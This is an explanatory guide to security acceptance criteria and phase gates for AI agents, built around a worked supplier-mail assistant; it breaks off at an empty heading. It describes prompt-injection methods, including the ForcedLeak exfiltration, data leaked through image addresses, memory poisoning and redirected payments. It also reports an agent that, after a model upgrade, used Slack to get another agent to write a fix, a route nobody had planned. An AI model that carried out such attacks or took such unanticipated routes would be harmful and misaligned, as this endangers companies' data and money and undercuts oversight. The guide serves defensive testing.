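# Security Acceptance Criteria as Phase Gates for AI Systems with a High Blast Radius

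## What a security gate is and what it has to limit

A security phase gate is a decision point between two phases of a system's development. The system passes only if it meets security requirements that its developers set beforehand. Passing usually gives an AI system more authority, such as permission to read another database, send messages outside the company, pay invoices, or change software that customers rely on. A system that fails keeps the permissions it already has and gets no new ones.

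Gates matter most where the blast radius is high, meaning that one mistake or successful attack could do wide or irreversible harm. Product managers developed gates to decide which projects deserved more money, and software companies had used a version of them for security for about twenty years before AI agents appeared.

### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, and a person has to act on that text before anything else happens. An agent is an AI model connected to tools, so its output can cause actions. The connecting software, called a harness, gives the model its instructions and the documents for the task, then carries out the model's requests, which are called tool calls. To approve an invoice, for example, the model produces a structured line that names a function, such as `approve_invoice`, and fills in the vendor and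 the amount. The harness passes the line to the payment system and returns the result to the model as text, which the model uses to produce its next call. This loop can run many times with nobody watching.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, shows what is new about agents with the example of a subscription to a document-signing service that is about to lapse during an invoice job. An employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and ask someone. Conventional software would stop because its rules do not cover the case. An agent may infer that renewing helps the task and try to pay, and both the vendor and the amount may fall within its limits. The company can then end up with a contract that nobody authorised, even if every component works as designed.

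An agent can do harm by honest mistake, but an attacker can also cause harm deliberately through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, to make it act for the attacker. This works because everything reaches the model as a single stream of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. An operating system can use hardware to keep trusted and untrusted code apart, but an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly explains that a language model has no comparable barrier between the developer's instructions and the document it is reading.

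The article's main example is ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce platform that researchers at the security firm Noma disclosed in September 2025. The attacker typed instructions into the description field of a web form for sales enquiries. The text stayed in the customer database until an employee asked the agent to process that enquiry. The agent then carried out both the employee's request and the attacker's instructions, which told it to send customer data to an outside server. The server's domain was still on Salesforce's list of trusted destinations, although its registration had expired and the researchers had bought it for about five dollars.

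O'Reilly concludes that the breach lies in the action and that defenders should focus their main effort there. A filter for malicious text has to recognise every form an attack might take, whereas checking a payment against a dollar limit has a definite answer. Such a check is an independent boundary, a control outside the model that holds whatever the model decides. ForcedLeak only partly supports this argument. Salesforce had such a control, the list of trusted destinations, but the list was out of date, which shows that these boundaries also need testing.

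### Three quantities to measure

OpenAI proposes three quantities for judging how much an agent could do. The *reachable surface* covers what the agent can read, which systems it can use, what it can do in them and where it can send information. The *effective blast radius*, or blast radius for short, is the harm still possible with the enforced controls in place. The *maximum completed effect* is the most serious outcome the agent can cause before a person or system independent of it has to make another decision.

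By definition, only enforced limits reduce the blast radius. A network rule that blocks unknown mail servers is an enforced limit. A line in the agent's instructions that forbids emailing customer data may improve its behaviour, but it doesn't reduce the blast radius because an injected instruction can override it.

The guide's own example shows how the quantities can differ. A company lets an agent summarise customer cases and draft replies, and an employee has to approve each reply before it goes out. The reachable surface is broad because the agent can read sensitive records and prepare a message to an outsider. Approval reduces the maximum completed effect along one route, since the agent can finish a draft but cannot send it on its own. However, the agent has already read the records by the time the employee sees the draft, and approval does not block other permitted routes out. If the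 same agent can open web pages, an injected instruction might make it request an address with a customer's details written into it, and no approver would see the request. A company that scored this agent as safe because a person checks the outgoing mail would have assessed only one of the routes by which data can leave. OpenAI therefore recommends limiting both what the agent can read and where data can go.

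The sample policy in the O'Reilly article lets a procurement agent pay only vendors on an approved register, requires human approval for invoices above $10,000 and rejects any above $50,000. It would block a $1.2 million payment even if the agent had been thoroughly deceived. But the rules apply to each invoice separately, so a hundred invoices of $10,000 would pass without human approval and total $1 million. The maximum completed effect depends on the whole sequence of actions open to the agent, so the policy also needs a limit on the rate or total of payments. The article does list rate limits among the things such a policy should contain. OpenAI makes the same point about tools, noting that access to sensitive data and the ability to send data externally may each look acceptable alone, but together they give the agent a way to disclose the data.

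None of the three quantities has a scale, and no formula exists for weighing a leaked medical file against an hour of lost service. OpenAI presents the quantities as a quick aid alongside a threat model, which is a written account of what could go wrong, who or what could cause it, and which control limits each case. They can turn a vague worry into a claim about a particular agent, which a test can then disprove.

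### From product gates to security gates

Robert Cooper, a business professor at McMaster University in Canada, gave the gate method its best-known form. In *Perspective third-generation new product processes*, Cooper (1994) traced the first generation to a NASA-based process of the 1960s and counted the "stage-gate" systems then in use as the second. The term "stage-gate" had first appeared in print in 1988. In the current version, set out in Cooper's *The Stage-Gate Model*, a product idea goes through stages of work, and senior managers meet at a gate before each stage. The team presents results agreed on in advance, and the managers judge them against stated criteria and choose Go, Kill, Hold or Recycle. A project must meet some criteria and should meet others, a division that Bergmann and Smolnik, in *Structuring and managing the new product development process*, describe as a way to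 rank projects as well as to stop them.

With phase gates, spending on a product grows from stage to stage only as people learn more about whether it will work. Security gates apply the same principle to an agent's permissions, which grow as evidence comes in about its behaviour and its controls.

Cooper's work is less helpful on whether gates improve security. He measured commercial success, and he owns the Stage-Gate trademark in Canada and Europe, though he has been frank about how the method goes wrong. His 1994 article found existing systems slow and bureaucratic. Many firms also have gates that seldom stop a project. In *Winning at new products*, Cooper (2006) reported that the best performers had gates at which mediocre projects "really do get killed", but that on average only about a third of companies used each of the good practices he listed for bringing a product to market.

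Microsoft applied the idea to security after a run of attacks on its products. Lipner (2010) recalled in *The Security Development Lifecycle* that the Code Red and Nimda worms were followed by a 2002 memo from Bill Gates on trustworthy computing, and then by "security pushes", for which whole teams stopped ordinary work to train, review code and run tests. The pushes brought quick improvements, but Lipner and Howard (2005) conceded in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* that they packed activities that belonged in several phases into a short period. The lifecycle, or SDL, spread the work across those phases. Teams wrote threat models during design, ran code-scanning tools during implementation and did focused testing during verification. Two to six months before the software was finished, a central team from outside the product group carried out a Final Security Review.

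The part of the SDL closest to an acceptance criterion is the "bug bar". An acceptance criterion is a requirement written so that a test can show it met or failed, with its threshold fixed before the test. Under Microsoft's *Phase 1* guidance, a project team negotiates a minimum level of security quality at the start, a security advisor approves it, and nobody may relax it later, even as the release date nears. Microsoft's *Establish security standards, metrics, and governance* gives an example of such a bar: the team must fix every known vulnerability with a "critical" or "important" rating within a set time. For the customer-case agent, "handles customer data responsibly" would be useless as a criterion, because no test could fail it. "In 300 cases with planted instructions, no data from any customer's record reaches an unapproved destination" can fail on a single case. (The number is only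 an illustration.)

Lipner and Howard wrote that Microsoft's final review was meant not only to pass or fail software but also to give management a general picture of how well it would withstand attack. Lipner still listed minimum criteria for each stage as a standard part of the process. These approaches are compatible if software that misses a fixed criterion cannot pass, and reviewers can also refuse software that meets every criterion but still looks dangerous.

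### Guidelines, milestone reviews and approval prompts

A guideline describes good practice, but a system that doesn't meet it can still go ahead. It is easy to confuse a guideline with a gate. OpenAI's checklist for security chiefs includes an "expansion gate", which calls for a company to document credible failures and abuses, the influences on the agent's decisions, and the actions that need approval before the agent's reach grows. A team could meet that item by writing the document, even if its contents were alarming. The checklist separately includes verifying that controls prevent harm, but it sets no threshold. The expansion item becomes a gate once the company decides which findings would block the expansion.

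Milestone reviews assess whether work is complete and on schedule. Cooper emphasises that a gate is instead a decision about what the organisation is about to commit. Even a project that is on time, with every document filed, may be unfit to receive access to the payment system.

An approval prompt appears while the agent is running and lets a person allow or block one action, such as sending a message. The person answering it has no reason to consider whether the agent should be reading the records at all. A gate settles that question before the agent gets access. The prompt is one of the controls a gate can test. The O'Reilly article uses "gate" differently, for automatic checks on individual actions, which are independent boundaries as defined above.

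In describing its extension of the SDL to AI, Microsoft (2026) has since warned against treating security policy as a mechanical checklist, because AI systems behave too flexibly for uniform rules. It still wanted the necessary security properties to hold in every case. Criteria could therefore specify the property, for instance that no untrusted text can authorise a payment, and let each team choose the mechanism.

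### Why security work slips, and why that is hard to undo

Security work and delivery compete for the same people and time. Microsoft says in its guidance that every organisation will at some point temporarily accept a security risk because of business priorities and limited resources, and it asks for an expiry date on each exception. According to Microsoft, AI model updates and new tools now arrive faster than traditional reviews can handle, which leaves less time for testing. OpenAI notes that if controls make legitimate work difficult, users may switch to tools with less oversight, so a team trying to win over its first users has a reason to postpone the controls.

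This gets worse when nothing goes wrong, because each day without trouble from an insecure agent makes the next risky connection feel safer. O'Reilly identifies this as the normalisation of deviance. But an absence of incidents is poor evidence of safety. It may only mean that nobody has attacked yet, and even the planted text in ForcedLeak did nothing until an employee asked about that enquiry.

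By the time someone finds the problem, the design may depend on it. Suppose a team gives its agent one standing credential for the customer database, the mail system and the web, because that was the quickest way to get a pilot working. A late test shows that injected text can make the agent move data from the database to the web. To fix this, the team has to split the credential, rework every workflow that assumed broad access, and remove features that people already use. It is much easier to refuse a permission before anyone relies on it.

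Some controls work only with a particular architecture. A payment limit can inspect a structured tool call, but if the agent emits free text, O'Reilly points out that only another language model can interpret it, and that model has the same weakness. Constraints on the agent therefore have to be in the design early, but sources disagree on how strict they should be. Data Protection Report, a law-firm blog that compares after-the-fact governance of agents to a Band-Aid, wants workflows defined in advance and tool use controlled by fixed program logic. That suits an agent with one job. O'Reilly doubts that it can work for a general agent, which may summarise a file and query company data in the same session, and prefers to grant narrow permissions for each action.

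The older software literature describes the same problem. Route Fifty's *How control gates can help secure the software development life cycle* (2009) warned that security controls missing from the initial requirements are either retrofitted or never added. Lipner and Howard argued that if a final penetration test finds many flaws, the team should go back to the phases that let them through, because patching only the flaws it found leaves the cause in place. That advice is sound, but the team has to act on it when the schedule has the least slack. How much more a late fix costs is a separate empirical question.

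Companies that deploy agents and laboratories that train models need gates at different points. A company that deploys agents often buys the model from someone else and then expands its permissions by adding a connector, giving it access to a wider database or requiring fewer approvals. Its gates belong before each such change. A laboratory that trains models has to account for the model itself becoming more capable. With the same sandbox and tools, a more capable model may find a sequence of actions that its predecessor missed, which can increase the maximum completed effect. Laboratories set thresholds for such changes in their safety frameworks and place gates before training, internal use and release. Training may involve tools, so some of the containment has to work before anyone has measured what the new model can do.

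## Dividing the work into phases and writing criteria for each

A new phase should begin whenever the system gains authority. To plan the phases, a team lists every change that would enlarge the reachable surface or the maximum completed effect, and puts a gate before each one. Project plans usually divide work by date instead, with a pilot in spring and a wider launch in autumn, but dates don't determine how much harm an agent could do. If an agent gets permission to send mail halfway through a pilot that everyone still regards as an experiment, the change goes through no gate because the plan has no milestone that week.

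Many of these changes are smaller than connecting the agent to email. OpenAI notes that searching tickets, changing records, sending data outside and administering a service carry different risks, so approving a service does not mean approving every action in it. Some products let administrators grant these actions separately. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes settings in the company's Claude Cowork that let an agent draft documents but never send them, or read and search but never delete.

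An agent can also gain authority while its list of tools stays the same, as when the company removes an approval step, adds mailboxes or lets the agent run overnight. A software update can have the same effect. OpenAI warns that a read-only connector may offer a write action after an update, and recommends blocking the new action until the responsible owner has reviewed it.

Teams can also divide the work into too many phases. If every new mail folder needs its own gate, reviewers will soon sign without reading. It makes sense to put changes that depend on the same control in one phase. For example, sending replies and editing records can share a phase if a person has to approve both. If the company later stops requiring approval for sending, sending needs its own phase.

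### An assistant for supplier mail

Suppose a manufacturer wants an AI assistant to handle email from its suppliers. (The company and its figures are invented.) The assistant's authority grows over four phases.

| Phase | New authority | Maximum completed effect if the controls hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads synthetic mail in a sandbox | Nothing outside the sandbox |
| 2 | Reads live mail and drafts replies | A bad draft in an employee's queue |
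| 3 | Sends replies and edits supplier records after human approval | A bad message or edit waiting for approval |
| 4 | Pays invoices of up to $500 without approval, at most 20 a day | $10,000 in payments a day |

In phase 1 the team writes all the mail itself, some of it hostile, so a failure does very little harm. Phase 2 introduces text from strangers together with confidential prices and bank details. This phase resembles shadow mode, in which an agent works on real inputs while the surrounding software blocks any outside effect. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of agent safety by Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), recommends shadow mode to measure how often real inputs differ from the test material and to catch leaks in ordinary work before they do harm.

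The phase 4 figure is 20 payments of $500 a day, or $30,000 if nobody looks at the account over a three-day weekend. Both figures assume that the payment system itself refuses any invoice over $500 and any payment after the twentieth each day. If only the assistant's prompt states these limits, the assistant's payment credential still works for any amount, and the maximum completed effect is the account balance.

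If the payment system's counter reset at midnight, it would allow 20 payments just before midnight and 20 more just after, for a total of $20,000 within minutes. A rolling 24-hour count prevents this and limits the total to $30,000 over any 72 hours.

Permissions from different phases can also combine to create new risks. In phase 3, an attacker might send a convincing notice that a real supplier has changed its bank account, and a hurried employee might approve the edit. While people still pay the invoices, someone may notice the change. In phase 4, the assistant would pay small invoices to the new account without human review. The gate before phase 4 therefore has to re-examine the permission granted in phase 3.

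### Permissions and model capabilities

The four phases are permission-based, meaning that each begins when the company lets the assistant do something new. Phases can also be capability-based, so that a new one begins when tests show that the model can do something it couldn't do before, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw without help. A company can read its agent's permissions from a configuration file but can only estimate capability, because a test that fails to bring out an ability does not prove that the model lacks it. However, an agent's behaviour can change a great deal while its permissions stay fixed.

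Anthropic saw this happen with an agent that helps staff respond to production incidents. The agent could read production logs, post in Slack and draft a report in Google Docs. In November 2025 the company moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and, according to Clinton, changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent noticed that it had already found the root cause and that no human had arrived yet. It used Slack to ask another agent, which could write code, for a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went into production.

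Clinton concludes that companies should limit an agent's access and actions rather than rely on what they believe today's model cannot do. The human review worked, which supports this advice. But the case also shows that Anthropic's original rating of the agent was incomplete. The rating had put the worst outcome at a few mildly sensitive log lines in a restricted channel. By November 2025, the agent could also use Slack to reach another agent with access to code, a route the older model had never used, so it could reach more than the rating assumed.

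A company that deploys agents can therefore divide its phases by permission, as long as it also makes a change of model a re-review trigger, meaning a change named in advance that reopens the gate. Qi and colleagues also give a reason for this trigger when they treat risk as a property of the whole system, including the prompts, memory, tools, runtime checks and approval steps. The same model can be safe in one arrangement and dangerous in another, so test results for one combination don't carry over to the next. If the manufacturer wants a new model in phase 3, that model has to meet the phase 3 criteria before it gets access to live mail, even though the permissions stay the same.

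### Three aids for rating a phase

Before the team writes criteria, it has to judge how dangerous each phase is and which controls the phase depends on. Anthropic's reviewers ask what untrusted content each proposed agent takes in, what actions it can take and on whose behalf, how large the blast radius would be if it went wrong, and what the company could observe. Clinton counts anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter as untrusted. He suggests estimating the blast radius by multiplying scope by severity, although he gives no scale for either. Good observability means that the logs distinguish the agent's actions from the user's and reach the system security staff already use to investigate incidents.

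In phase 2, every supplier email is untrusted. The assistant can read and draft emails, and the team has to decide whether it does this under an employee's identity or its own. The blast radius depends on which mailboxes it can open, since one purchasing clerk's inbox holds far less than all the department's inboxes combined.

The four questions work less well on harm that involves no attacker. Clinton writes that if an agent takes in no untrusted content, the agent-specific risk is near zero and the company should move quickly. But his own incident agent did something nobody had planned, even though Anthropic had rated its untrusted content as "none". That rating may also have been too low, because production logs often record text that outsiders supply, such as the web address a visitor requested.

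In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", offers a shorter test. He warns that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. People tend to underestimate how many tools can communicate externally. The customer-case agent could leak data through web requests, but an image or a link shown to the user can also carry data out in its address.

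In phase 2, the assistant could still communicate externally, even though it cannot send mail, if the mail program loads images whenever an employee opens a draft. A planted instruction could make the assistant insert an image whose address contains the company's negotiated prices, and opening the draft would send those prices to the attacker's server. The test for phase 2 therefore has to cover the period when employees read the drafts.

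Willison also distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because he considers that rate "very much a failing grade" in web security. A supplier inbox accepts mail from anyone, so an attacker can keep trying. If each hostile email had an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who sent 20 would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

The trifecta applies only to data theft, as Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledges. An attacker who wants money from the phase 4 assistant has no need to extract any data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case too. Under Meta's rule, an agent should have at most two of the following properties within one session:

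- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three without starting a new session should not work autonomously. It needs a person to approve its actions or, in Meta's words, "another reliable means of validation". A new session begins with an empty context, which removes whatever the agent read before.

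Meta adapted the idea from web browsers. Under Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, browser code may combine at most two of three dangers: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Programmers can remove the second danger by rewriting the code in a safer language. Nobody yet knows how to make a language model reliably ignore planted instructions, so agent developers have to restrict what the model reads, what it can access or what it can do.

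Meta illustrates the choice with an email assistant, so its rule is easy to apply to the manufacturer. The manufacturer could have the assistant process mail only from trusted senders, but attackers can break into a supplier's mailbox. It could also withhold private data, but then the assistant could not answer questions about orders. The remaining option is to restrict the assistant's actions, as phases 2 and 3 do. In phase 2 the assistant has properties A and B, and in phase 3 it has all three, but a person approves each message and edit.

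Phase 4 gives the assistant all three properties and drops the approval for small payments. Under Meta's rule, this is acceptable only if the payment system's checks amount to reliable validation. A $500 limit keeps the amount small but doesn't confirm that the company owes it. The check would be much stronger if the system also matched each invoice to an employee-created purchase order and paid only into bank accounts that an employee had verified. Meta doesn't specify how reliable the validation must be, so the manufacturer has to set that standard in its own criteria.

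Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover some risks, such as agent mistakes, excessive privileges and users who confirm a warning without reading it. An agent with only two of the properties can also be dangerous. One with A and C but no private data could still alter or delete something on a stranger's instructions, and Willison urges great caution wherever untrusted input can trigger a change of state. Meta's original diagram labelled some pairs "safe". After readers objected, one of the people behind the rule agreed with them, described the rule as a minimum bar and said the team had made the diagram clearer.

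McKerchar, of the security firm Sophos, argues in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that the agents companies most want are the ones that read private data, understand outside material and act on it. He adds that over-restricted pilots have failed because the agents were not useful. If he is right, Willison's and Meta's tests will flag most of the valuable projects, and their main use will be to show which control each project depends on.

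None of the three aids estimates how likely an attack is. McKerchar calls the threat "mostly theory" so far, meaning that the best-known cases are researchers' demonstrations. He also cites a Google study that found a 32% rise in malicious injection attempts on public web pages between November 2025 and February 2026. That is thin evidence for predicting attacks on one company's inbox, which is a reason to rate phases by their possible consequences.

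### What a usable criterion contains

Suppose the project plan requires the assistant to "resist prompt injection". That requirement doesn't specify which attacks, what counts as resisting or how many failures are too many. A usable criterion has eight parts. Rewritten for the gate before phase 4, the requirement might look like this:

| Part | The rewritten requirement |
|---|---|
| Threat | An outsider plants instructions in an email or attached invoice to make the assistant pay the wrong account. |
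| Test conditions | The exact model, prompt and tools planned for phase 4, connected to a copy of the payment system that holds no real money. Testers may revise their attacks as they go. |
| Observable effect | The payment log shows a completed payment to an account that no employee has verified. |
| Threshold | Zero such payments. |
| Sample size | 300 attack attempts, spread over at least ten methods. |
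| Evidence kept | The hostile emails, every tool call, the payment log and the version of each component. |
| Owner | The head of accounts payable, who does not manage the team building the assistant. |
| Consequence of failure | The assistant stays in phase 3. After a fix, the team repeats the whole test with new attacks. |

The threat named in a criterion ties it to the threat model. OpenAI lists eight classes of attack or failure to test, including prompt injection, stolen or excessive authority, runaway execution and tampering with logs. For each phase, a team can check the list for classes that have no criterion. The list also includes memory poisoning, which is easy to miss in this example. If the assistant keeps notes about suppliers, an instruction hidden in a March email could enter the notes and redirect a payment in April.

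The test conditions have to match the system that will run, and how much a pass proves depends largely on which attacks the testers choose. The observable effect should come from a record outside the model, such as the payment log, which shows whether money moved regardless of how the assistant explains its actions. Some teams have another language model read the transcripts and judge whether the agent behaved well. Qi and colleagues warn that fluent explanations can mislead such judges, and prefer fixed checks for hard rules.

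OpenAI separates attempted actions from completed ones, and the criterion should do the same. If the assistant tries to pay an attacker and the payment system rejects the payment, the attack has failed and the criterion is still met. The team should still count the attempt. If 40 of the 300 attacks led to a rejected payment, only one control prevented the payment in those 40 cases.

When no attacks succeed in a test, the sample size determines how much that result can prove. If attacks succeed with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 300 attempts, this is 5% when *p* is about 1%. A run of 300 attempts with no successes therefore supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of attacks like these succeed, but it cannot show that none will. Supporting a claim of fewer than 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts with no successes.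 These figures apply only to the kinds of attack the testers tried.

Fixed controls need far fewer trials. Software that compares an amount with $500 should give the same answer every time, so testers can concentrate on cases where a programmer might have made a mistake, such as $500.01, an invoice in another currency or two payments that arrive at the same time. The smaller testing effort is another reason to enforce limits outside the model.

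Keeping the evidence lets someone else check the result. Qi and colleagues recommend that the record of each run include the versions of the model, prompt and tools, each tool call with its arguments, the permission checks, and any approvals or human interventions. Each criterion should have one named owner whose bonus and deadlines do not depend on a pass. The criterion should also state from the start what happens if the system does not meet it and who may grant a waiver, because people will otherwise negotiate both under deadline pressure.

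### Criteria for the four phases

The assistant must meet the criteria below before entering each phase. The numbers are examples, not recommended values.

| Before phase | Threat | Test | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The sandbox has a route to the outside. | From inside the sandbox, a script tries 50 outside addresses by web, mail and name lookup. | No connection succeeds. |
| 1 | Live passwords or keys are in the sandbox. | A tester searches its files, settings and memory. | The tester finds none. |
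| 2 | Planted text makes the assistant leak data. | The assistant processes 300 hostile synthetic emails, and testers open every draft. | No confidential data reaches an outside server. |
| 2 | The assistant has more authority than the plan allows. | A tester uses its credential to try sending, deleting and editing, 20 times each. | The mail and record systems refuse all 60 requests. |
| 2 | Drafts waste employees' time. | Purchasing staff grade 200 drafts. | At least 85% need only small changes. |
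| 3 | A message or edit changes after approval. | A tester alters the text, recipient or attachment of 100 approved items. | The system blocks all 100. |
| 3 | Reviewers approve without reading. | Over two weeks, the team mixes 40 faulty items into ordinary work. Ten of them change bank details. | Reviewers stop at least 36, including all ten bank changes. |
| 3 | Staff cannot reverse a wrong edit. | Staff try to restore 20 altered records. | They restore all 20 within an hour. |
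| 4 | Payments exceed the limits. | A tester uses the assistant's credential to try 50 payments that break the amount or daily limit, some around midnight. | The payment system refuses all 50. |
| 4 | Planted text redirects money. | The 300-attempt test described above. | No payment goes to an unverified account. |
| 4 | The assistant pays duplicate invoices. | The team submits 100 duplicates with small differences. | The assistant pays no more than two. |
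| 4 | Nobody is watching. | On an unannounced holiday weekend, the team simulates a run of bad payments. | The employee on call stops payments within 30 minutes. |

The reviewer test before phase 3 is unusual because it tests employees as much as software. Human approval is the control that lets the assistant have all three of Meta's properties in that phase, so the company needs evidence that the approval works. McKerchar warns that people rubber-stamp requests when they receive too many. He suggests letting safe, frequent actions through automatically and reserving human review for rare, irreversible ones. He also recommends binding each approval to a single request, so that an agent cannot simulate or reuse it. The altered-message test partly checks this binding by changing an item after a person has approved it.

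An employee who passes the weekend test by responding within 30 minutes may still be too late to save the first $10,000, because twenty payments can go out in seconds. A quick response would prevent the next two days' payments, reducing the weekend's possible loss from $30,000 to $10,000. If the company cannot accept a loss of $10,000, it has to lower the payment limits.

### Hard caps and graded scores

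Most of these thresholds are hard caps, which a single violation can break. The draft-quality threshold is a graded score, and its minimum is a matter of judgement. Qi and colleagues recommend setting hard caps on catastrophic events and breaches of firm rules, then a minimum for how complete the evidence must be, and improving success rate, speed and cost only within those bounds.

Averaging all the criteria into one score can hide a security failure. Suppose the assistant scores 96 for reply quality, 98 for record accuracy, 94 for speed and 88 for resisting attacks. The average is 94, which would clear a pass mark of 90. But 88 could mean that 12 of every 100 attacks succeeded, and better replies don't make up for that. With a hard cap on successful attacks, the assistant fails regardless of its other scores. Qi and colleagues likewise advise against averaging results from stress tests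 with results from normal operation.

If every small defect had a hard cap of zero, hardly any system would pass, and staff would learn to ignore the gate. Qi and colleagues therefore reserve strict limits for severe leaks, such as passwords and keys, and grade minor exposures. The manufacturer similarly tolerates two duplicate payments in 100, since each costs at most $500 and the company can ask its supplier for a refund, whereas a payment to a criminal's account may be impossible to recover.

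A cap of zero also gives a team an incentive to test less, because ten attempts are much more likely than 300 to produce a clean result. The fixed sample size removes this incentive. The evidence minimum prevents the team from counting runs without usable logs as clean. If 15 of the 300 runs lack such logs, the team has shown only that 285 were clean, and it should repeat the other 15 before it claims a pass.

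A cap's figure is harder to justify than its form. Qi and colleagues write that many teams tolerate catastrophic events in fewer than 0.1% of high-risk test scenarios, but they cite no source. For a payment assistant, that figure could be too lax or needlessly strict, depending on how many attacks the assistant faces and how much each could cost. The manufacturer would do better to derive the threshold from the loss it can afford.

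### Why the threshold comes before the result

A team will find it hard to set an honest threshold after seeing the results. If two of the 300 attacks succeed, the success rate is 0.67%, and "under 1%" looks like a sensible standard, especially to people who have promised a launch date. If the team had set the threshold at zero beforehand, the same result would keep the assistant in phase 3. Microsoft's bug bar guards against the same pressure because nobody may relax it as the release approaches.

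Repeated testing can produce a false pass even when nobody changes the threshold. If attacks on the assistant succeed 1% of the time, it has about a 5% chance of passing a test of 300 independent attempts without a failure. A team that runs the test five times on the unchanged system and reports only the best result raises that chance to about 22%. The criterion should state how many runs the team may make, and the team should keep the results of all of them.

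Developers who fix the system between runs may repair only the cases that failed and leave the underlying weakness in place. Qi and colleagues describe how teams can overfit to a familiar test set in this way, and recommend using hidden tests and replacing the cases regularly. The rewritten requirement therefore calls for new attacks after a fix. The old attacks are still worth replaying to check that the faults stay fixed, but they no longer measure how the assistant would do against a new attack.

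Sometimes a criterion turns out to be badly chosen. For example, the leak test might count a harmless request for the company's own logo as a failure. The team can then correct the criterion, but it should record the change and the reason, and run a new test under the corrected criterion. A small trial run can catch many such errors in advance, as long as its results don't count towards the pass.

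### Criteria for updates and withdrawal

In May 2026, scientists, AI companies and government safety institutes met in Singapore to discuss AI safety research and the management of agents. Their consensus includes a principle called validated deployment, which says that an agent's release criteria should match its level of autonomy, the sensitivity of the field it works in and the range of things it can do. The criteria should also cover updates and withdrawal, so that they continue to apply after the agent is released.

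Under this principle, developers of agents build the test environments and grading methods, and the organisation that deploys the agent sets criteria for its own setting, including when to expand or restrict the agent's autonomy. Independent evaluators then check the result under realistic, changing conditions. The consensus gives no numerical thresholds and notes that there are still few established practices for testing agents. It therefore supports how the manufacturer builds its gates but does not confirm any of the figures in them.

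The manufacturer's table lacks the criteria for taking authority away that the principle calls for. For phase 4, the company could decide in advance that a single payment to an unverified account, or an hour without payment logs, will return the assistant to phase 3 the same day. Employees would then approve every payment until the assistant had passed the phase 4 gate again.

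## Testing that injected content triggers no actions

Before the manufacturer lets its assistant pay invoices unsupervised, it needs evidence that text planted by a stranger won't make the assistant do things nobody asked for. A project plan might state this criterion as "injected content triggers zero actions". To test it, the team has to decide what counts as an action, how to tell that the planted text caused it, and how much useful work the assistant must still complete. The team also has to know how much a passing result proves.

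### Actions and their causes

For this test, an action is any request from the model that other software carries out or tries to carry out. Most actions are tool calls. Calls that only read data count, because a search through confidential files is often the first step in stealing them. Actions also include notes that the agent saves to its own memory and effects that need no tool call, such as a mail program loading an image from an address the model wrote. The definition excludes the wording of the agent's answers, so planted text that only makes a summary misleading needs a separate criterion.

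An action is attempted when it reaches the tool boundary, where the harness hands the call to a system such as a payment system or mail server, and completed when it changes something in that system. OpenAI illustrates the difference with a coding agent fixing a bug in a private repository. The repository contains instructions to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. If the repository's rules block both changes, the agent may have wasted some time, but nothing unsafe reaches production.

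Read strictly, "zero actions" means zero attempts, which is a very hard standard for a language model to meet. A more workable criterion allows no completed actions and caps the attempt rate at, say, 1%. An agent that exceeds the cap fails the gate even if every attempt was blocked, because its safety depends too heavily on one control.

It is harder to establish whether the planted text caused an action. If the assistant opens a supplier's bank details while processing a hostile email, it may be following the email's instructions, or it may do the same for any email from that supplier. Testers can distinguish the two by running the same task with and without the planted text. The clean version should have harmless text of about the same length in the same place, so that only the instruction differs. Models vary from run to run, so a single clean run is a poor baseline. If the assistant looks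 up bank details in 12 of 100 clean runs and 31 of 100 hostile ones, the planted text accounts for about 19 extra lookups per 100 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 30.

Testers should compare the details of each call as well as its name. In a payment task, both versions will call the same payment function, and a successful attack may change only the account number.

A marker goal makes most of these comparisons simpler. The testers plant an instruction to do something harmless that no ordinary task would involve, such as creating a calendar entry whose title is a random code. If the code appears nowhere else in the test material, an entry with that title can only have come from the planted instruction. Using a different code in each planted item also lets the testers identify which one worked.

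Testing only with harmless markers can be misleading, though. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *AgentDojo*, a widely used test environment for prompt injection, that attacks rarely succeeded when the attacker's goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing out a security code. A model that creates a stray calendar entry might still refuse to pay a stranger. The test therefore needs some goals with realistic stakes, which testers can try on copies of the company's systems that hold no real money or data.

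### A floor on completed work

An agent that does nothing would pass a zero-action test. AgentDojo deals with this by reporting three rates:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- **Targeted attack success rate** is the share of attacked cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

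A gate can set a minimum for both utility rates and a maximum for attack success. Utility under attack matters because some attacks only stop the assistant from doing its work. A hostile email can make the assistant abandon the day's queue without triggering any action, which leaves the purchasing department's work unfinished. Most of the models that Debenedetti and colleagues tested in 2024 lost 10 to 25 percentage points of utility under attack.

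In the same tests, several defences raised benign utility, presumably because they put more emphasis on the user's original request. But a detector that stopped the agent whenever it suspected an injection flagged too much harmless text and cut utility sharply, a drop that a team measuring only attack success would have missed.

The floor also has to cover tasks in which outside text gives the agent legitimate instructions. An invoice may ask the customer to quote a reference number with the payment, and an assistant that ignores every instruction in a document will leave it out. *StepGuard* (2026), a paper on models that check an agent's individual steps, tests its method on a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which includes helpful third-party instructions and longer tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life. The manufacturer could build its own version from 100 ordinary supplier emails, 30 of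 which contain a legitimate request, and require the assistant to handle at least 90 correctly. It should set a separate minimum for the 30 emails with requests, because an assistant could ignore 10 of those requests and still reach 90.

### Running the test

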